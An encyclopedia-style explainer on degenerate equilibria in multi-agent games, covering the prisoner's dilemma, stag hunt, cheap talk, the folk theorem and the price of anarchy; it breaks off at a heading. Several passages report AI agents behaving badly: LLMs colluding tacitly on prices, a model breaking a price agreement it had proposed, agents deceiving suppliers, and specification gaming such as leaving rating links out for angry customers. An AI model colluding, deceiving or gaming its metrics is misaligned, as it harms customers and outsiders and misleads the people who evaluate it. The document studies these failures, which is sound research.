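# Degenerate solutions that satisfy a stated objective in multi-agent games

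## What is a degenerate solution in a game with several agents?

In game theory and in research on artificial intelligence, a degenerate solution is an outcome that meets the objectives a designer gave to a set of agents, or is stable under those objectives, but does not achieve what the designer intended. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Degenerate solutions often arise because the designer specifies a payoff, score, rule or instruction (the stated objective) but leaves out other things that the designer or the people affected care about (the unstated values). With several agents, they can arise even when nothing was left out.

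In a simple pricing example, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and told each, in everyday terms, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not hint at colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The models did not know how demand responded to price and could not exchange messages; each saw only past prices and its own sales. They soon settled on prices well above the competitive level for a single round. Under one wording of the instructions, their profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have earned. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or making an agreement.

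Both models followed their instructions, and neither firm's owner has grounds for complaint, but the customers bore the cost. Neither instruction mentioned customers or competition, even though competition is a large part of why societies let firms pursue profit.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player.

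The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in early 1950. In the usual story, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the other robber), and confessing is called "defecting".

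The following table shows the game's payoffs in points instead of prison terms, using the values in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Column. Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, in which defecting alone (5) beats mutual cooperation (3), which beats mutual defection (1), which beats cooperating alone (0).

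Two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 point each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, defines as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If only one player switches to cooperating, that player drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting while the other cooperates rises from 3 points to 5.

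Mutual defection is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Mutual cooperation would make both better off. Outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto frontier. The other three outcomes are all on it, including the two lopsided ones, because the defector would lose two points in moving from 5, 0 to 3, 3. An outcome on the frontier can therefore be unfair. If the players took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2.5 points each, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

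Game theorists often call an equilibrium the "solution" of a game. Flood and Dresher seem to have thought their game was a counterexample to this usage, and the colleagues who played it a hundred times did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on their draft, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, because players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other. An equilibrium is only a stable outcome. All the players may dislike it, and real agents may never reach it.

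The prosecutor's position is different because he designed the game. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payments, such as an auction or a voting rule. The prosecutor's offer is a mechanism, and it works very well, because he wants two convictions and gets them in equilibrium. Mutual defection is bad for the robbers but good for him, so calling an equilibrium degenerate makes sense only once we say whose purposes it fails.

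"Degenerate game" has a separate, technical meaning in work on computing equilibria. Von Stengel calls a two-player game degenerate if some strategy that mixes *k* pure moves has more than *k* pure best responses, for example when two replies to a single move tie for best.

### Specification gaming

Researchers who train single agents have long had to deal with specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

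A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to miss one of these conditions, which leaves the specification, in their words, "too broad and potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution". They blame the specification and not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

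Krakovna's earlier *Specification gaming examples in AI* reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so an arm that drops the block has failed without gaming anything. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives two testable conditions: the model's developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly under some evaluation function. In one of the paper's eight settings, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It games the specification if it leaves the link out more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. All the frontier models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

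These definitions suit one agent with one score. Manheim (2018) extends the subject to several agents in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Each agent has a goal and optimises a metric that imperfectly represents it. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. The two sellers both did well, so their case is not a failure by this definition. A definition that includes it has to consider who loses. The losers may be the players themselves or people outside the game, and sometimes the players get a full score without achieving anything of value.

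### Players who hurt themselves

Mutual defection is the clearest example of players doing badly by their own payoffs, even when those payoffs are correct. Defecting is still rational if the payoffs cover everything each player cares about, including any sympathy for the other, because the argument for it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not on selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may all have less success than if they had not. Agents working faithfully for two different charities could get stuck with payoffs of 1, 1, just as two bank robbers do.

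Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a game where the players' interests partly overlap. One of their low-stakes examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gets what they wanted, but if every assistant does the same, hardly anyone can book a table.

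A single designer who controls both agents has left the total payoff out of the objective. If each agent instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, both get 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if one of them defects, and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperating dominates. When two designers have separate interests, each has stated correctly what they want, but neither can rewrite the other's payoffs, and the equilibrium is still bad for both.

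Everyone can also lose because the objective is faulty, and from the outside this may look like a prisoner's dilemma. In one of Manheim's models, each agent's metric is its own contribution, but the goal depends on the sum of all contributions. The outcome improves as the sum rises to a threshold, then gets sharply worse beyond it. He compares this to fishing groups in separate regions that each see only their local catch until the whole fish population collapses. If the groups share a goal, a metric that included the total catch would let them see the danger. A more accurate metric would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs are already accurate.

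Plain miscoordination is a failure, but I think calling it a degenerate solution would stretch the term. Hammond and colleagues, for example, trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

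The blocked road does not meet the drivers' shared objective, and it is unstable because one driver could clear it by changing sides. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more damage.

### Outsiders who pay

Sellers in a market face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price high is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run competing vending machines in a simulation, and Reece (2026) quotes a news account of one such contest. The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at its rivals' customers.

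Sol's rivals had reason to feel cheated, but not the customers, who saved a cent a bottle because of the broken promise and would save more if the rivals cut their prices too. Competition is supposed to push sellers into the mutual-defection cell, where prices are low, so in a market the cooperative cell is the degenerate one.

The sellers' payoffs alone do not show this. Two sellers keeping prices up and two neighbours sharing the upkeep of a well could have the same payoff matrix. The difference is that the high prices hurt customers, whose payoffs are not in the matrix. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean undesirable cooperation, typically in secret and at another party's expense. Adding the customers as players would not by itself make the high price Pareto-dominated, because once the sellers are earning the most they jointly can, at least one of them would earn less at any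 other price. The objection to the high price depends on something missing from the sellers' instructions, such as the customers' interests or competition law.

An instruction with that gap allows collusion but does not guarantee it. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models competed for money in the same kind of contest and did not collude, although all three deceived their suppliers, who are also outsiders. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices near the monopoly level under some ways of deploying the models and competitive prices under others.

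### Scores with nothing behind them

Suppose an editor pays two reviewers one point each when their verdicts on a paper match and nothing otherwise, and both reviewers accept every paper without reading it. Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both also earn the highest pay available, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. Honest reviewing takes longer and can at best pay the same. The reviewers meet the editor's condition for payment without providing the judgements the editor wanted. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the verdicts carry no information about what the reviewers know.

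A contest can produce a milder version. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models compete to make the most profit with real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all fifteen businesses lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It had spent only $65 per business on advertising. Spending little on a weak venture may be good sense, so "gaming" is probably too strong a word, even though the model won a business contest without selling anything.

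Empty scores and collusion can overlap. The two reviewers are cooperating at the editor's expense, and Hammond and colleagues count unwanted cooperation as collusion even when the agents' interests coincide. In practice, the two problems differ in what the loser gets. A cartel's customers pay too much but still get their drinks, while the editor has paid for reviews and gets none.

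## Which games have cooperative, mutually defecting or empty equilibria?

Small changes in a situation can change its equilibria. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat who have a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each would row even if the other did not, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does. The first seating arrangement becomes a prisoner's dilemma if there is no dinner waiting and each man would rather rest whatever the other does, even though both would prefer rowing together to resting together.

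### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

In games like these, game theorists write T for the "temptation" payoff for defecting alone, R for the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P for the "punishment" for mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S (for example, 5, 3, 1 and 0), and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

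Letting the players move in turn does not prevent mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it the next day. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

Some theorists think this makes the prisoner's dilemma a poor model of cooperation, because a problem whose solution is not an equilibrium cannot be solved without changing the game. They prefer the stag hunt, in which R is higher than T. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses these payoffs:

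| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. The hare equilibrium is worse for both, but it is safer. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3, so hunting stag is better for Row only if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant". In general, defecting is risk-dominant in a stag hunt when T + P is greater than R + S.

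Larger groups need far more trust. Suppose ten hunters have the same payoffs and the hunt fails if anyone leaves. Each must be at least 75% sure that all nine others will stay, or about 97% sure of each one if they decide independently. Hume made the same point about draining a meadow, which two neighbours can agree to do but a thousand cannot. Moving in turn, however, solves the two-person stag hunt. The first hunter can go after the stag knowing that the second will then do best to join in.

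In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or go straight (defect). Mutual defection is now the worst outcome, so T > R > S > P. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives an example in which both drivers get 3 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 5, and both get 0 if they crash.

Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 5 by going straight. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, but the drivers disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/3. They then crash in four cases out of nine and average 5/3 each, less than the 3 they would each get if both swerved.

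The payoffs are symmetric, so they give no reason to favor either driver. *Evolutionary game theory and the rationalist behaviorist controversy* concludes that the players need something outside practical reasoning, such as a skilful deception. A convention about who gives way would also work. With many players, chicken describes jobs that need some volunteers but not everyone. Each person does best by helping when few others do and not helping when most do, so a stable outcome can leave a few people doing all the work.

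### Shared payoffs and opposed payoffs

Giving each agent the sum of the two payoffs removes the prisoner's dilemma but not the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt. Each hunter now scores 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they split up. When both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag alone still lowers the score from 6 to 3. The change makes hunting stag less risky, because a hunter now needs to be only 3/8 sure that the other will hunt stag. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal should therefore hunt stag.

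In common-payoff games, also called team games, every agent gets the same payoff. The best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on the highest possible score. But so is any outcome that no agent can improve alone, even if two agents could improve it by changing together. Such an outcome can be poor by the designer's own measure, even though the agents have no conflict of interest and the objective leaves nothing out.

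Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, analyse a three-player team game. Each player picks one of two options, and all get 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose by tossing a fair coin, because whichever option a player picks, the other two both pick it with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is then 1/4.

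In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and all equilibria give the same payoffs. To see why, take two equilibria, A and B, and suppose Row plays its strategy from A while Column plays its strategy from B. Compared with B, only Row has changed strategy, so Row does no better than in B. Compared with A, only Column has changed strategy, so Column does no better than in A, and Row therefore does no worse. Row's payoff in A is thus no higher than in B. Exchanging A and B shows that it is no lower either.

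Every outcome of a zero-sum game is on the Pareto frontier, so the players cannot end up at an equilibrium when another outcome would be better for both. An equilibrium can still be bad for people outside the game or fail to produce what the game's designer wanted.

These guarantees about equilibria do not extend to three players. For example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and loses whatever the two players gain, but each of the two players still does better by defecting. Similarly, a market in which customers lose exactly what the sellers gain is zero-sum overall, but the sellers still face a dilemma among themselves.

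### Cheap talk

Communication can make cooperation easier, but it also adds an empty equilibrium. In a cheap-talk game, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message doesn't directly affect either player's payoff, and the sender can lie.

Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, as Wolitzky explains in *Lecture 4* (2024) of an MIT course. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as an equilibrium in which the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows, and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. The sender has no reason to send informative messages if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to act on messages that carry no information. This equilibrium exists even when both want exactly the same thing, although in that case there is also one in which the sender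 reveals everything.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes games in which the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the truth, and the sender wants an action higher than the truth by a fixed amount *b*, the sender's bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they prefer.

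Full honesty is not an equilibrium here, because if the receiver believed every report, the sender would add *b* to it. But vague messages can be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

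With *b* = 0.1, for example, the sender can report "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above. The receiver responds with the middle of each interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so is indifferent between the reports. Every other sender prefers the report assigned to their value. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling.

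The boundary between the two intervals lies at 1/2 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, the "low" interval shrinks, and at *b* = 1/4 it disappears, leaving only babbling. Three intervals are possible only if *b* is below 1/12. So the number of possible intervals, and how much information can get through, depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

Before the sender learns the truth, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel therefore thought it natural to expect that one, and Wolitzky describes later work that gives this some formal support. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and that the receiver always believes the message. This rules out babbling in the example above if we also require that higher values never lead to lower messages or actions, but babbling is still an equilibrium of the original game.

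If sender and receiver have exactly opposed interests, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling. But talk can still be useful when the sender is strongly biased. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The buyer would learn nothing from being told that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

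### Repeating a game a known number of times

Whether the rewards and punishments that Nash pointed to can make cooperation an equilibrium depends on how the repeated game ends.

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. Both defect in round 100 because no later round depends on what they do. In round 99, both know that they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so they gain nothing by cooperating. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and every earlier round. Each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they could have had by cooperating throughout. The result holds even if the players do not know the exact number of rounds, as long as they share the knowledge of some upper limit.

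The argument works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also keep believing this after seeing evidence against it. After 49 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player following the argument would still expect the other to defect in round 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games of fixed length much like games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

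A little doubt about the other player's strategy can restore cooperation. In a 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues, a player thinks the other might be using "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In some equilibria of this game, both players cooperate until near the end.

Backward induction also rules out fewer outcomes when the single round has several equilibria. In a stag hunt repeated a fixed number of times, players can agree to hunt stag in the last round if everyone has behaved well and hare if not. Hunting stag then rewards good behavior in earlier rounds, and players have no reason to deviate from either plan in the last round because both are equilibria.

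### Repeating a game with no known end

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) of another round. Mathematically, this is the same as an endless game in which players value each round at δ times the one before, so δ is also called the discount factor. A higher δ means a longer expected game or more patient players.

The simplest way to support cooperation is the "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If both players use it, each gets R in every round, for a total of

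R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator adds the loss in each later round, R − P. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. At that threshold, the game lasts two rounds on average. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

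When δ is below 1/2, no threat can sustain steady cooperation with these payoffs, because permanent defection is already the harshest punishment available. The players may still be able to take turns exploiting each other, although steady cooperation would earn them more in total. Whoever is exploited this round gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, then 0 again, and so on, which averages 5δ / (1 + δ) when later rounds count for less. Refusing would bring permanent defection and an average of 1, so taking turns is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/4.

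Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible, but it does not remove permanent defection, which is an equilibrium at any δ. Skyrms points out that repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If each player must choose once and for all between grim trigger and always defecting, with δ = 0.6, the total payoffs from the matrix used here are:

| | Column uses grim trigger | Column always defects |
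|---|---|---|
| **Row uses grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Row always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor δ of 0.6, both players using grim trigger is an equilibrium, and so is both always defecting. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 4.5 from each strategy. When δ is between 1/2 and 0.6, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a player with the same belief would defect.

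### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and permanent defection are only two of a vast number of equilibria. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It has several versions with different conditions.

Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than some equilibrium of the single round as the average of an endless game. Anyone who deviates triggers a permanent return to that one-round equilibrium, as in grim trigger. This equilibrium of the repeated game is subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies are still best replies after any history of play, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

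Fudenberg and Maskin allowed harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. If two players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each more than their minimax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After a deviation, the players punish each other for a limited time and then return to the original plan. If someone deviates during the punishment, it restarts.

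For games with three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin added a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of achievable payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. The group can then reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the player they are punishing. The three-player matching game fails this condition because all the players always get the same payoff. Two of them could hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but they would also get 0. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4.

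These versions also assume that players can see each other's past actions. Players may need a public random signal to achieve an exact average, but they can get close by alternating between outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimax payoff is 1. Patient players can therefore sustain either full cooperation or a very lopsided arrangement. Suppose that in every 30 rounds, both cooperate in 11, and Row cooperates while Column defects in the other 19. Row averages 1.1 and Column about 4.27. Row accepts this because defecting would lead to permanent mutual defection and an average of 1.

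Repetition can create a bad equilibrium in a game that had none. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, both players get 1 if they both choose C and −1 if they both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets 0 and the other gets −2. C is better whatever the other player does, and mutual C is the best outcome for both. But patient players can be in an equilibrium where both choose D in almost half the rounds and average barely more than 0. A player who switches to C when both are supposed to choose D triggers a period of punishment by D, and loses more from the punishment than the switch gained.

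The folk theorem explains how selfish agents can cooperate without contracts, but it explains persistent conflict and exploitation equally well. In a market, the threats that sustain cooperation can also support a price that harms customers. Rasmusen (1992) notes that subgame perfection rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an endless game. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that even in a long two-player game with a fixed end, a small chance that one player is "crazy" in a suitably chosen way can support nearly any outcome that the endless game allows.

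The payoffs and the players' patience therefore rule out some outcomes without predicting which of the others will happen. Fudenberg and Maskin later wrote that the theory of repeated games "does not make sharp predictions", as quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. That paper's experiments did support one prediction, since cooperation became rare as people gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) found, across many such experiments, more cooperation where it could be an equilibrium. Which equilibrium learning agents reach depends on how they learn as well as on the game.

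### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium can be slightly or far worse than the best outcome. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring this gap by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. When the objective is a cost, their measure, the price of anarchy, is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

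The standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, everyone uses it. This is an equilibrium with an average travel time of one hour, because no driver can get there faster by switching.

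A planner who sent a fraction *x* along the narrow road would get an average cost of

(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*².

The average travel time is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where half the drivers take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes. That average is 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody loses any time. Drivers do not reach this split on their own because each one considers their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. A toll equal to the cost of that delay would make the planner's split an equilibrium.

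In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that if travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total, the worst possible ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the minimum total is 4/3 in any road network. The bound also limits Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In their example, drivers split evenly between two routes and take 1.5 hours each. Adding a shortcut that takes no time draws everyone onto the same route, and the trip then takes 2 hours, which is again a ratio of 4/3.

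There is no such limit when congestion builds up more suddenly. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and takes an hour. A planner would send about 21% of drivers along the wide road, which would cut the average to about 0.28 hours. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. But Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total travel time in equilibrium is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic.

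The same comparison works for other games, with total payoffs in place of costs. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, a ratio of 3. In the stag hunt, the ratio is 8 to 6, or 4/3 again, for the worse equilibrium, while the better equilibrium has no loss. These ratios make sense only if the players' payoffs can meaningfully be added and zero is a natural starting point, as it is for travel time. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would leave the players' incentives unchanged but shrink the ratio from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. The measure also covers only the costs included in the calculation, so a traffic plan with a price of anarchy of 1 may still send every car past a school.

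The table lists the settings with their equilibria. For repeated games, it uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Setting | Equilibria it admits | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Mutual defection only | Nothing to decide |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag; both hunt hare; a random mixture | Trust: with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter must be more than 75% sure of the other |
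| Chicken | One gives way and the other does not; a random mixture with crashes | A convention, a commitment or a bluff |
| Common-payoff team game | The best joint outcome, and often poorer ones | Whether agents can coordinate a change that none can make alone |
| Two-player zero-sum game | One or more, all with the same payoffs | The choice does not affect payoffs |
| Cheap talk | Babbling always; informative equilibria if interests are close enough | Whether the receiver expects messages to mean something |
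| Prisoner's dilemma, known number of rounds | Defection in every round | Nothing, unless players doubt each other's rationality |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no known end | Permanent defection always; steady cooperation if δ is at least 1/2; almost any average above 1 each if players are very patient | Expectations, history and how the players learn |
| Traffic with many small drivers | One total travel time, often above the optimum | Nothing to decide; the loss depends on how sharply congestion rises |

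## Which of the possible equilibria do optimising agents reach?

When a game has several equilibria, game theorists call the question of which one players reach "equilibrium selection". In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium.

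In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter loses 1 point (4 − 3) by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium and 3 points (3 − 0) by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium and get 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare. Hare has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant, although stag is payoff-dominant.

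The same two losses give the 75% certainty that a hunter needs before choosing stag, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4. Harsanyi and Selten thought rational players would still choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In models where players are less rational, they tend to reach the risk-dominant one.

### Populations that make rare mistakes

Suppose 100 hunters pair off at random in each round. Each chooses whatever would have done best against the previous round's mix of choices, but has a small probability ε of making a mistake. If everyone is hunting stag, about 25 hunters must err in the same round to make hare the better choice, whereas about 75 must err to make stag the better choice if everyone is hunting hare. The probabilities of these two switches are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. As ε shrinks, switches from hare to stag become far rarer than switches from stag to hare, so in the long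 run the group hunts hare almost all the time.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which successful strategies spread and random "mutations" keep changing some players' strategies. They proved that rare mutations select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two strategies and two symmetric equilibria. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for players who see only some past play, choose the best reply to it and occasionally err.

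Reaching the long-run equilibrium may take a very long time. With a 1% error rate, the chance that 25 of the 100 hunters err in the same round is about one in 10²⁷, so a group that started with stag would in practice keep hunting stag. *Coalitional stochastic stability*, a working paper, credits this objection to Glenn Ellison and adds that change can be faster when a population can move through a series of similar states.

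The result also depends on how often people make mistakes in each state. If stag hunters were more careful and erred with probability ε⁴, the probability of the group leaving stag would be about ε¹⁰⁰, and the group would end up hunting stag. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitable error rates can select any stable state. Risk dominance is a reasonable first guess about where trial and error leads, but the starting point and the way agents learn can matter more.

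### Aggression in Gathering

Computer scientists have studied this question with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its total reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent gets one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the shooter.

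After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other and recorded the average scores. When these scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

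More patient agents were more aggressive. Patience can make cooperation an equilibrium when players can punish defection, but these agents acted only on what they currently saw and could not remember an earlier attack. For them, patience mainly made it more worthwhile to spend time removing a rival.

Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, another of the paper's games, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Hunting together was the harder skill there, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Agents may therefore settle on an outcome partly because the behaviour that produces it is easy to learn, which a payoff matrix does not show.

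### Learning to reciprocate

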